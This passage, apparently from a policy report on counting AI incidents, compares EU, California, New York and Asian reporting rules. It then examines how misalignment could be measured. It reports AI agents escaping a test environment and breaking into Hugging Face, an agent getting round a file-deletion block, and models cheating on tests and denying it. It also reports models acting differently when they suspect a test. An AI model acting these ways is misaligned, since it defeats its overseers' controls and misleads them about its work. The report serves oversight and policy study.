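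Daniel Atherton, an editor of the AI Incident Database, told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny. He still defends the database. He argues that news is one of the best public sources on AI's harms and that "without tracking failures, we can't fix them". Engineers need to know how a failure happened to prevent it, and one well-documented case can show them.

A count of correctly recorded incidents can also set a lower bound on harm, but the data must be cleaned first. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for chatbots and self-harm and found 77 entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases were left. They argue that even a database that overcounts probably remains below the true total for most kinds of harm, because so much goes unreported. That is likely for chatbots, but the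 lower bound is too far below their estimate of 4 million conversations to help refine it.

A lower bound is also a poor guide to trends. If a database lists 20 incidents one year and 60 the next, the true total could have fallen from 1,000 to 500.

But a lower bound is enough for some decisions. Mengesha and colleagues report that the American Civil Liberties Union had documented 10 wrongful arrests involving facial recognition through 2024. They could not determine whether such arrests were becoming more or less common per search, because nobody has a full count of the searches that state and local police run. A police chief deciding whether to require other evidence before an arrest can act on the 10 cases without knowing the rate.

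## Which governments collect AI incident reports by law, and what will they publish?

Counts based on press reports leave out incidents that only the companies involved know about. A law that requires companies to report incidents could reveal some of these, and the European Union, California and New York have each passed one. But the reports won't necessarily become public statistics. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, and the law doesn't specify whether it must include numbers. The EU's main reporting rule doesn't require anyone to publish a total, and it will have little practical effect before December 2027.

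### The EU's rule for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act of 2024 places many of its strictest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. These include software for hiring, education, credit and border control, and AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts and toys. The provider of such a system is the organisation that develops it or sells it under its own name. Under *Article 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. These national authorities check whether products on sale comply with EU law.

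Under the Act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, an incident or malfunction is serious if it causes at least one of the following, even indirectly:

- someone dies or suffers serious damage to their health;
- critical infrastructure suffers a severe disruption that cannot be undone;
- someone breaches EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- property or the environment suffers serious damage.

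Near misses don't count. The other harms must be severe to count, but the item on fundamental rights doesn't mention severity. On a literal reading, biased software that rejects one job applicant could trigger a report, while a warehouse worker's sprained wrist would not. DLA Piper notes that industry has criticised many of the terms as vague or undefined.

The deadline depends on the harm. A provider has at most two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. It has at most 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report anything else. Within those limits, the report is due as soon as the provider has established a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A death must be reported as soon as the provider suspects a link. A provider that needs more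 time can file an incomplete report and complete it later.

The reporting period starts when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. A provider that doesn't look for incidents will therefore have fewer to report. Automated monitoring helps but misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were technical failures, which engineers can probably spot more easily than discrimination.

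The national authority has seven days after receiving a report to take appropriate measures. It must also immediately notify the European Commission of every serious incident, even if it takes no action, so the Commission will have most of the data for a European total without requesting more.

That total would have large gaps, however. If another EU law already imposes an equivalent reporting duty on a provider, or if the system is a medical device, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights. The provider would report a death caused by diagnostic software to the medical device regulator, so anyone counting all AI-related deaths would have to combine the two sources.

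### Guidance that is still a draft

Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft almost eight weeks late, on 26 September, and opened a consultation on it, as announced in the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). According to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*, the draft's examples of an incident or malfunction include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. A provider has to report one of these only if it leads to serious harm.

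Lawyers at Latham & Watkins expected the final EU guidance on reporting serious AI incidents to apply from 2 August 2026 (*European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*). The European Commission still listed the guidance as under preparation when it proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, and no final version appears to have come out since.

Sidhu and colleagues found that the Commission's reporting template has fields for an incident's start, end and detection dates but doesn't formally define them, which matters for anyone compiling statistics from the reports. The "end" could be the day the provider fixed the software or the day the victims were compensated. If one country counts incidents by start date and another by detection date, a fault that began in 2028 and was detected in 2029 will be counted in different years. The template also focuses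 on harm to users, whereas the OECD's proposed reporting framework covers a wider range of people and groups, such as the applicant in the hiring example, who is harmed by a system the employer uses.

### What the Digital Omnibus did to Article 73

On 24 July 2026, the EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect three days later. The package, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones the core rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on the availability of standards, but the Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

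Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus didn't postpone it. But it covers only providers of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Few companies, if any, therefore seem to be required to file a report under Article 73 today.

Many high-risk systems will remain outside Article 73's reporting requirement even after December 2027. The Act exempts those that were on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that this exemption covers a whole type and model, not just the copies already sold. If a company sells the first copy of its hiring software in November 2027 and another 5,000 over the next three years without changing the design, none of these customers' incidents would be reportable. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August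 2030 even if their design stays the same.

The Omnibus also moves machinery out of the Act's main regime. The Commission must add equivalent requirements, including one on incident reporting, to the EU's machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Injuries caused by factory robots may therefore be reported separately from other AI incidents.

These staggered dates would make an early European total very hard to interpret. The table below lists them with the dates for general-purpose models, which come from FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) and Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

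| Date | Change that could raise the number of reports |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2027 | Those duties extend to models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | New or redesigned stand-alone high-risk systems come under the rules |
| 2 August 2028 | New or redesigned high-risk systems in regulated products follow |
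| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

Report counts from before and after each date may not be comparable. If the number of reports doubled between 2027 and 2028, the most likely explanation would be that more companies had to file them.

### A separate duty for general-purpose models

The EU already has one reporting duty with practical effect, which covers general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". These are the most capable models, of the kind that power leading chatbots. Their providers must track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty, in Article 55, and describes the template the Commission has published for it.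 The National Law Review confirms that the Omnibus left the duty on its original timetable.

At least one company, OpenAI, has filed a report, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, writes that the EU AI Act may not have required it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. If companies report whenever they are unsure, the total will include events outside the legal definition, and if they stay silent when unsure, it will miss events within it. A change in legal advice could therefore change the total as much as a change in safety could.

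Besides collecting reports, the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In November 2026, the AI Office covered incidents in a presentation on technological developments to the Act's Advisory Forum, a group of outside stakeholders. Some information about incidents therefore reaches people outside the Commission, but a briefing is not a regular public series.

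### Will the EU publish a total?

Article 73 does not require national authorities or the Commission to publish the reports they receive, or even the number of reports. The Omnibus adds a duty to publish the AI Office's enforcement decisions, such as fines and binding commitments. A count of those decisions would show how often the Office acted against companies, but it would not measure serious incidents, since an incident can happen without any breach of the rules and not every breach hurts someone.

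The Commission says Article 73 is meant to detect risks early, ensure accountability, enable quick action and build public trust. Confidential reports can serve the first three aims, but they give people little basis for trust if the public never learns how many incidents occurred.

If the Commission did publish totals by country, it would have to decide which country to count each incident in. Under Article 73, the report goes to the authority where the incident occurred. The Omnibus makes an exception for high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Their providers will report to the AI Office, which then passes the information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If such a system, made by a company based in Ireland, harms someone in Portugal, the AI Office would inform the Irish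 authority. A national count compiled from each authority's files would add the incident to Ireland's total, and a country with many technology companies would look more dangerous than it is.

### California's annual report

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers death or injury from stolen or tampered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, and certain cases of lost control or deception by a model. A report must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it in a short, plain statement, and say whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack,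 a legal research service.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. That authority need not be Cal OES. The law makes the 15-day duty "subject to" the 24-hour one, and it isn't clear whether a developer that has told the police must still report to Cal OES. If it doesn't have to, some of the most dangerous incidents could be missing from the state's annual report.

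The public can't request the individual reports because the law exempts them from the California Public Records Act. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security.

The public will learn about these incidents mainly through the annual report. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor "anonymized and aggregated information" each year about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the previous report. It must leave out anything that would compromise the same four interests or that another law prohibits it from revealing.

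The law neither requires nor forbids a count. A number is the most natural form of aggregated information, and a bare total probably wouldn't reveal a trade secret. But Cal OES could write that it had reviewed "a small number of incidents, mostly involving internal use" and argue that it had complied. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* page, last archived in August 2026, listed due dates every January until 2038 and no filed reports. Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* lists the office's earlier reports, several on cybersecurity, so the new one will probably appear there too.

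If the report does give a number, readers would need to know three things about it. First, it covers incidents that Cal OES has reviewed rather than those that occurred that year, so an incident from December may appear in the following year's figure. Second, members of the public can also submit reports, which Cal OES may review but doesn't have to. If it reviewed only some of them, the total would depend partly on how much time its staff had. Third, the reporting duty applies even when the harm occurs outside California, so the figure would count incidents with certain companies' models wherever they happened, rather than measure harm to Californians.

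The first total may well be zero. Most of the law's categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the injury must result from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model. A chatbot that gave three patients dangerous medical advice would normally not qualify. A total of zero would therefore be good news about catastrophes but almost no evidence about everyday harm.

### New York and the federal government

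New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of a critical safety incident. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version of the act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, her office said that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred, and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services would issue annual reports. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

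The two states share a definition, so their figures could be compared more easily than most. Adding them together would count some incidents twice, because a developer that operates in both states would report the same incident to each.

No comparable federal duty existed when California passed its law, although SB 53 allows for one. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's, and developers could then follow that instead. The federal rule wouldn't have to require developers to send reports to California. If most developers switched, the state's total could fall towards zero even if the number of incidents stayed the same. Congress has considered smaller steps, such as a 2024 House bill, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, which would have had the standards agency NIST study the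 need for voluntary reporting. The bill expired without becoming law.

### Asia

India had no law requiring AI incident reports as of 2025, according to *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025). Agarwal works at India's Department of Telecommunications. India's laws on telecoms, cybersecurity and personal data cover hacking and data breaches, but many AI failures are neither. For example, a phone company's AI spam filter might block legitimate messages from a hospital. The company would not have to report it, because no one broke into the network or leaked any data.

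Agarwal and Nene propose that India add AI incidents to its telecoms rules, with mandatory reporting of high-risk failures in a standard format and one government body to manage the data. They think this would suit the many countries without a general AI law. They also consider the EU's threshold too high for telecoms, because a network that slowly gets worse, or that gives some neighbourhoods poorer service, may never suffer a "serious and irreversible disruption". In November 2025, India's government published AI governance guidelines that recommend a national database of AI incidents. The guidelines can't compel companies to contribute, so the number of entries would depend heavily on which companies choose to.

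South Korea, Japan and China have rules related to AI incidents, but none produces an obvious total. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. They must also submit the results of their safety measures to the science ministry, but not a report on each incident. Under Japan's 2025 AI law, the government analyses cases in which improper use of AI infringed people's rights, and companies are expected to cooperate. China's 2023 rules require providers of generative AI to report illegal content they discover to the authorities. Illegal content there includes some political speech, so a count of these reports would partly measure censorship.

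The table compares the rules that require reports of individual AI incidents.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | Article 73 doesn't require one |
| EU, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No requirement found |
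| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Cal OES, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Annual aggregated report, with or without a count |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | State government | Annual reports planned |

### Why keep the reports confidential?

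The usual argument for confidentiality is that it encourages companies to report candidly. The developer may be the only one who knows that an incident took place, and it has to decide whether the event meets the definition. If it expects every report to appear in the newspapers or in a lawsuit, it has reason to read the definition narrowly and to avoid investigating too closely. Agarwal and Nene observe that telecoms companies are often reluctant to disclose AI incidents because of commercial sensitivity and damage to their reputations. According to act legal, the Commission tries to reassure companies by making clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

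Even compulsory reporting depends partly on companies' candour. A legal duty helps, since a company that hides an incident risks a penalty. But the penalty deters only if the authority has some chance of finding out, and that chance may be small for an incident inside a company's own offices. Protecting employees who report concerns raises the chance somewhat. California also exempts those employees' reports from public records requests.

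Security is a stronger reason to withhold details. A report that someone stole a model's weights may describe a weakness that the developer hasn't fixed or that other developers share. Trade secrets are another reason, since explaining why a model failed may reveal how the developer trained it.

The case for publication is that without it, only the authority can learn from the reports. Other developers can't check whether they have the same fault, hospitals and employers can't consider reported faults when they choose a product, and voters can't tell whether the regulator is doing its job. If Cal OES received 30 reports and did nothing, the exemption from public records law would make that hard to discover. A company may also be more willing to report if the published total shows that its competitors do.

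Most of the reasons for secrecy apply to the details of an incident, while an indicator requires only the number. Publishing "eight reports in 2027, of which two involved a death" wouldn't help a hacker or a competitor, or give a claimant's lawyer a name. Authorities can therefore usually publish totals without undermining the reasons for secrecy. Engineers also need to know what went wrong, but an authority could separately share anonymised descriptions once the developer has fixed the fault.

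### When the numbers are small

Aggregating incident reports may not hide which developer filed them, because frontier AI has only a handful of developers. Suppose two developers file one report each and Cal OES publishes a total of two. Each then knows that a competitor had an incident. If the press has already reported on a suspected theft of model weights, a rise from zero to one in that category would practically confirm it.

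Leaving out the small figures doesn't always help. Suppose there are six reports, five about internal use of a model and one about use by customers. If Cal OES withholds the one but publishes the five and the total, anybody can subtract. It would have to withhold the split altogether, or choose a less precise format:

| What Cal OES publishes | What readers learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| "Six reports: five internal, one from customer use" | The level, the trend and where incidents arise | May identify the developer behind the single case |
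| "Six reports" | The level and the trend | Says nothing about the kind of incident |
| "Between one and nine reports" | That incidents occurred | A rise from two to eight would be invisible |
| "Fourteen reports over three years", with the split | The level and the kinds of incident | Arrives late and hides changes from year to year |

The second option seems best for a yearly indicator, with the breakdown published every few years, when there are enough cases. If the total is one or two, competitors can still tell that something happened, but not what. That is much less harmful than leaving the public unable to tell six reports from none.

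The EU's rules for high-risk systems will eventually cover many providers across 27 countries, so the Commission could publish tables of serious incidents by type of harm and sector with much less risk of exposing anyone than California would face. Small countries would have the same difficulty as California if they published them on their own, but they could leave the detailed breakdown to the Commission.

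## Does any official measure track misalignment?

No government appears to publish a regular count of AI misalignment cases. California comes closest to collecting one, because SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report some cases of deception by a model even if nobody was harmed. The UK government tests models for misaligned behaviour and funds a count of cases that users report online, but neither produces an official indicator.

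### Why misalignment is hard to count

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes two cases in which an AI system deleted a user's files. In one, a user told Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear a cache, and it erased an entire drive, including years of photographs. The agent seems to have misunderstood its instructions, which is a malfunction. In the other, an AI system recognised a block on deleting files and found another way to delete them, which suggests misalignment. A count based on harm would treat the two cases alike.

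To tell misalignment from other causes of an incident, an investigator needs evidence about why the system acted as it did. Suppose an agent emails a customer's data to a stranger. It may have obeyed a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, misread a vague request, or acted on a tendency it picked up in training. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends giving investigators access to activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools the agent used. Developers and the companies that deploy agents hold most of this information, and public databases rarely include it.

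Even the developer may be unsure why a model misbehaves. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company suspected that several changes that had each looked beneficial had combined to cause the problem. An agent's written reasoning can help explain its behaviour, but doesn't always reflect what drives it.

The best-documented case so far shows how much work an investigation can take. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident using over a thousand extremely long transcripts, and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable. A small fraction of the activity was missing from the data, and OpenAI redacted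 some figures to protect its intellectual property. Few incidents will get this much scrutiny. The harm here was also visible, but if a model misleads its developer and breaks nothing, there may be no complaint to investigate.

### What California's law would catch

Two of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident bear directly on misalignment. One is loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury". The law doesn't define loss of control, and the injury need not be serious, so a robot that ignores a command to stop and breaks a technician's finger could qualify. An agent that ignores the same command and deletes a hospital's records would not qualify unless a patient were hurt as a result.

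A third category, harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, also covers models that evade control. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Most failures that cost money but injure nobody are too small to qualify.

The deception category doesn't require any harm. According to the text on Counsel Stack, it has these conditions:

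- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer;
- it does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring;
- this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour;
- the way it happens demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first condition excludes many cases, such as an agent lying to a customer about having finished a job, because the agent is deceiving a user rather than the developer. The last condition requires judgement, so two companies could disagree about whether to report the same event.

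The table shows how some hypothetical events fall under the two categories and under the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires harm but not necessarily injury.

| Event | Loss-of-control category | Deception category | OECD incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent ignores a stop command and injures a technician | Yes | No | Yes |
| An agent ignores a stop command and deletes a firm's database | No | No | Yes |
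| A model hides its actions from its developer's monitors, harming nobody | No | Yes, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No, a hazard at most |
| A model does the same in a test designed to provoke it | No | No | No, a hazard at most |
| An agent tells a customer that it has finished work it never did | No | No | Only if the lie leads to harm |

The Hugging Face break-in is harder to classify. It injured nobody, so the loss-of-control category would not apply. The deception category could apply if the agents deceived OpenAI itself and the event met the risk condition. The exception for tests designed to elicit deception probably wouldn't apply, because the break-in happened during an evaluation meant to measure hacking skill.

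The law covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but doesn't require them to. Developers also can't report deception that they fail to discover.

California's Office of Emergency Services could still count deception cases separately in its annual report, because each incident report must explain why the incident qualifies. This would probably be the first official count of deception by AI models. New York uses the same definition and could publish a similar count. On its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, the California office also invites developers to submit confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries could also contain evidence of misalignment, but the law exempts them from public records requests.

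### Loss of control in the EU's code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, covers loss of control mainly as one of four risks that signatories must assess and reduce. The others are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company that found its model resisting shutdown in a test would have to consider this in its risk assessment, but would not necessarily have to report an incident.

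Under the code, as under the Act itself, reporting depends mostly on whether harm has occurred. But the code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems. California would count unauthorised copying of weights only if it led to death or injury. However, California's deception category has no direct counterpart in the EU's definition of a serious incident.

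European reports could include more detail about causes. The third draft of the code called for a description of the chain of events and a "root cause analysis". Ezell and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the EU had not explained how to conduct this analysis or what information to use. If the EU clarifies this, the Commission could eventually count how many serious incidents involved misalignment, though it would still miss most cases of misalignment that caused no serious harm.

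### How incident databases label such cases

The MIT AI Incident Tracker has a category for misalignment. It sorts incidents into seven domains and 24 subdomains, and one subdomain is AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. Sidhu and colleagues describe the taxonomy but don't give the number of incidents in that category. The number would be hard to interpret anyway, because the tracker uses a language model to classify incidents from published reports, and the classification may depend on whether a journalist writes that a chatbot "went rogue" or calls the same failure a glitch.

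The AI Incident Database hosts the MIT taxonomy and several others. One of these records technical causes of failure and marks each as "known" or "potential", which suits misalignment well because an editor can record a suspicion without presenting it as fact. But Sidhu and colleagues found that no taxonomy had been applied to the whole database, so the database can't provide a complete count of misalignment incidents.

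The OECD's monitor is even less informative. In March 2026 it recorded press coverage of the study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, which documented nearly 700 cases, as a single incident, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). The entry gives the harm type as "Economic/Property", and none of its labels refers to misalignment. The monitor also labelled one of the articles a hazard because the article reported no direct harm. In August it combined over 300 reports from a single month into one more entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The monitor therefore lists two incidents for the roughly one thousand that the researchers counted.

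### Counting scheming from posts on X

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Their study, funded by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, such as an agent openly disobeying its user, so it is closer to a count of misalignment in general.

They collected posts from X that mentioned AI alongside words suggesting deception or alarm, and that included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. Language models then screened and scored them:

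| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected, October 2025 to March 2026 | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 for evidence of scheming-related behaviour | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removing duplicates | 698 |

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, meaning that the evidence favoured a scheming-related explanation over a mundane one but was partial, concerned minor behaviour or had credibility problems. A threshold of 6 would have reduced the total to 182. No incident scored 9, and one scored 8. In that case, an AI agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected the agent's code for a widely used software project.

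The scoring seems reasonably consistent. On 52 test posts, the chosen model's scores were slightly closer to the consensus of two human reviewers than the reviewers' scores were to each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). But all the scores were based on the same screenshots, so their agreement doesn't show that the screenshots were genuine or that the users described the context correctly.

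Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. This makes it less likely that the increase came only from more people discussing the subject. It could also have come from people using agents more, as companies released several new ones during those months. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they have no denominator and can't tell whether models became more inclined to scheme.

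Later figures suggest an uneven trend. The project, now called the Loss of Control Observatory, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double June's number, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). June's total was therefore probably around 200 or less, well below the 319 from February and March. Agents may have behaved better in the spring, users may have posted less about them, or the observatory may have changed its method.

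A second collection draws mainly on other sites. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents from GitHub, Hacker News and the forum LessWrong. A language model rated 3.4% of them severe and about 41% negligible. The reports are unverified. The largest category is "overeagerness", when an agent does more than the user asked, which many users would call a nuisance rather than misalignment.

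Despite their weaknesses, these collections find cases that other databases miss. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database had only a small fraction of their 698 incidents. Newspapers rarely cover incidents as minor as a deleted folder. The most harmful cases were also the hardest to attribute to scheming, because a misunderstanding could explain several of them equally well. A government that counted only serious harm would therefore get fewer cases, but not necessarily clearer examples of misalignment.

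### What tests of AI models have found

Tests avoid some of these problems because the tester sets the task, keeps the transcript and knows how many times the model had a chance to misbehave. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the UK's AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

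AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulated cybersecurity evaluations more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so the result shows what the model would attempt but not how often the public version would succeed.

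The American standards agency NIST has looked for cheating in transcripts of past agent evaluations. People checked each case of successful cheating that it reported, but NIST cautions that its figures show what its current tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model. NIST had collected the data for other purposes, and the models and number of attempts varied between tests.

Both bodies belong to governments, so their results are official. But the results come from separate studies with different tasks rather than a regular series, so they are not yet official indicators of misalignment.

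Developers publish their own findings in system cards, documents that accompany new models. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, most of which METR believes happened in real use. Anthropic's system cards are the source for 21 of the 24, and an OpenAI blog post is the source for the other three. Anthropic may have published more detail than OpenAI, so these counts don't show whose models misbehave more often.

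The most systematic comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It compares 20 models on "reward hacking", which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the task properly. It runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

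InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Rates can also differ widely within one company, since Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs.

### Why a test rate is not an incident rate

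A model's test rate is the same in every country, so it can't show which country has more incidents. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate, for example, is 0.8% for both France and Japan. The number of incidents in each country depends on how many people use each model, what they use it for and what happens when it misbehaves.

Suppose that people in a country give model A 100 million tasks a year and model B one million, and that one task in 1,000 offers a way to cheat. Suppose also that, given the chance, model A cheats as often as the best model in Gray Swan's test and model B as often as the worst, and that one cheat in 100 harms somebody.

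| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 million | 1 million |
| Tasks that offer a way to cheat | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Cheating rate | 0.8% | 62.8% |
| Cheats | 800 | 628 |
| Harmful incidents | 8 | About 6 |

Model A causes more incidents even though Model B is far more likely to cheat. Gray Swan's test provides only the cheating rate, so the other inputs would have to come from elsewhere. If testers choose scenarios that encourage cheating, the rate will also be higher than the share of ordinary tasks in which the model cheats.

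The rate also depends heavily on the set-up. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Most agents that saw a cheat copied it even when it was labelled as rejected. A test of agents working alone could therefore greatly underestimate how often they would cheat in a company that runs them in teams.

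The measured cheating rate is harder to trust when models suspect they are being tested. Suppose a model cheats 10% of the time when it takes a task to be real and 1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 80% of runs, the measured rate is 2.8%. If a later version suspects a test in 95% of runs, the measured rate falls to about 1.5%, even though the model behaves no better in real use.

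Experiments can also exaggerate misalignment. Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite critics who think that some experiments push models into playing the part of an evil AI. They also found cases in which Google's Gemini treated a real conversation as a test and adjusted its answers, so test-related changes in behaviour may also occur in real use.

### The case for test rates as an early signal

Test rates still have important advantages over incident counts as an early warning. Testers know the denominator and can give the same tasks to each new model. The rate doesn't depend on someone noticing the misbehaviour, recognising it as unusual and posting it on X. Testers can also find a problem before the public has access to the model, as AISI did with GPT-6 Astra, whereas an incident count can only rise after something has gone wrong.

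Cheating on a trivial task matters here if it predicts worse behaviour elsewhere. Cawley (2026) reports this argument in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, an article on Gray Swan's results. Some evidence supports it. InternetUA describes Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. Vaid found that agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem at a rate of 70%, compared with 32% for agents that had seen no earlier work.

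The direction of change matters more for a warning than the exact rate. If one year's models cheat in 5% of runs and the next year's cheat in 20% on the same tests, regulators have reason to investigate even if neither figure matches real use. The comparison fails if developers train their models on the tests, which is why Gray Swan keeps its tasks private. It can also fail if newer models are better at recognising tests, but a rise in cheating would then be especially worrying, because models that suspect a test would normally cheat less.

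The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, combines evidence from tests and real incidents in a scale of warning levels. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* assigns Level 1 to signs of lost control that appear only in research or tests, and Level 2 to isolated incidents in real use or several research findings that point to the same problem. In August 2026, IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* put recent incidents reported by OpenAI and Hugging Face, by Anthropic, and by AISI at Level 2. The scale depends on expert judgement, but it can include warnings from tests before there are any incidents to count.

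Those incidents also show that the line between a test and an incident isn't always clear. The one AISI reported began as a British safety evaluation, during which agents took unauthorised actions on the real internet, as Stokel-Walker describes in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. An indicator that excluded everything that happened during testing would leave it out. AISI's later test of GPT-6 Astra was a response to incidents of this kind, which had shown the testers what to look for.

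## What do official counts of failures in other sectors show?

No government publishes a regular count of incidents involving general-purpose AI, but two American agencies receive reports about AI in particular products. One collects reports of crashes involving automated vehicles, and its monthly data come close to an official AI incident indicator. The other collects reports of problems with medical devices, some of which contain AI. Neither agency requires companies to report how much people use the product, so incident rates can't be calculated from the reports alone.

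### How the US counts automated-vehicle crashes

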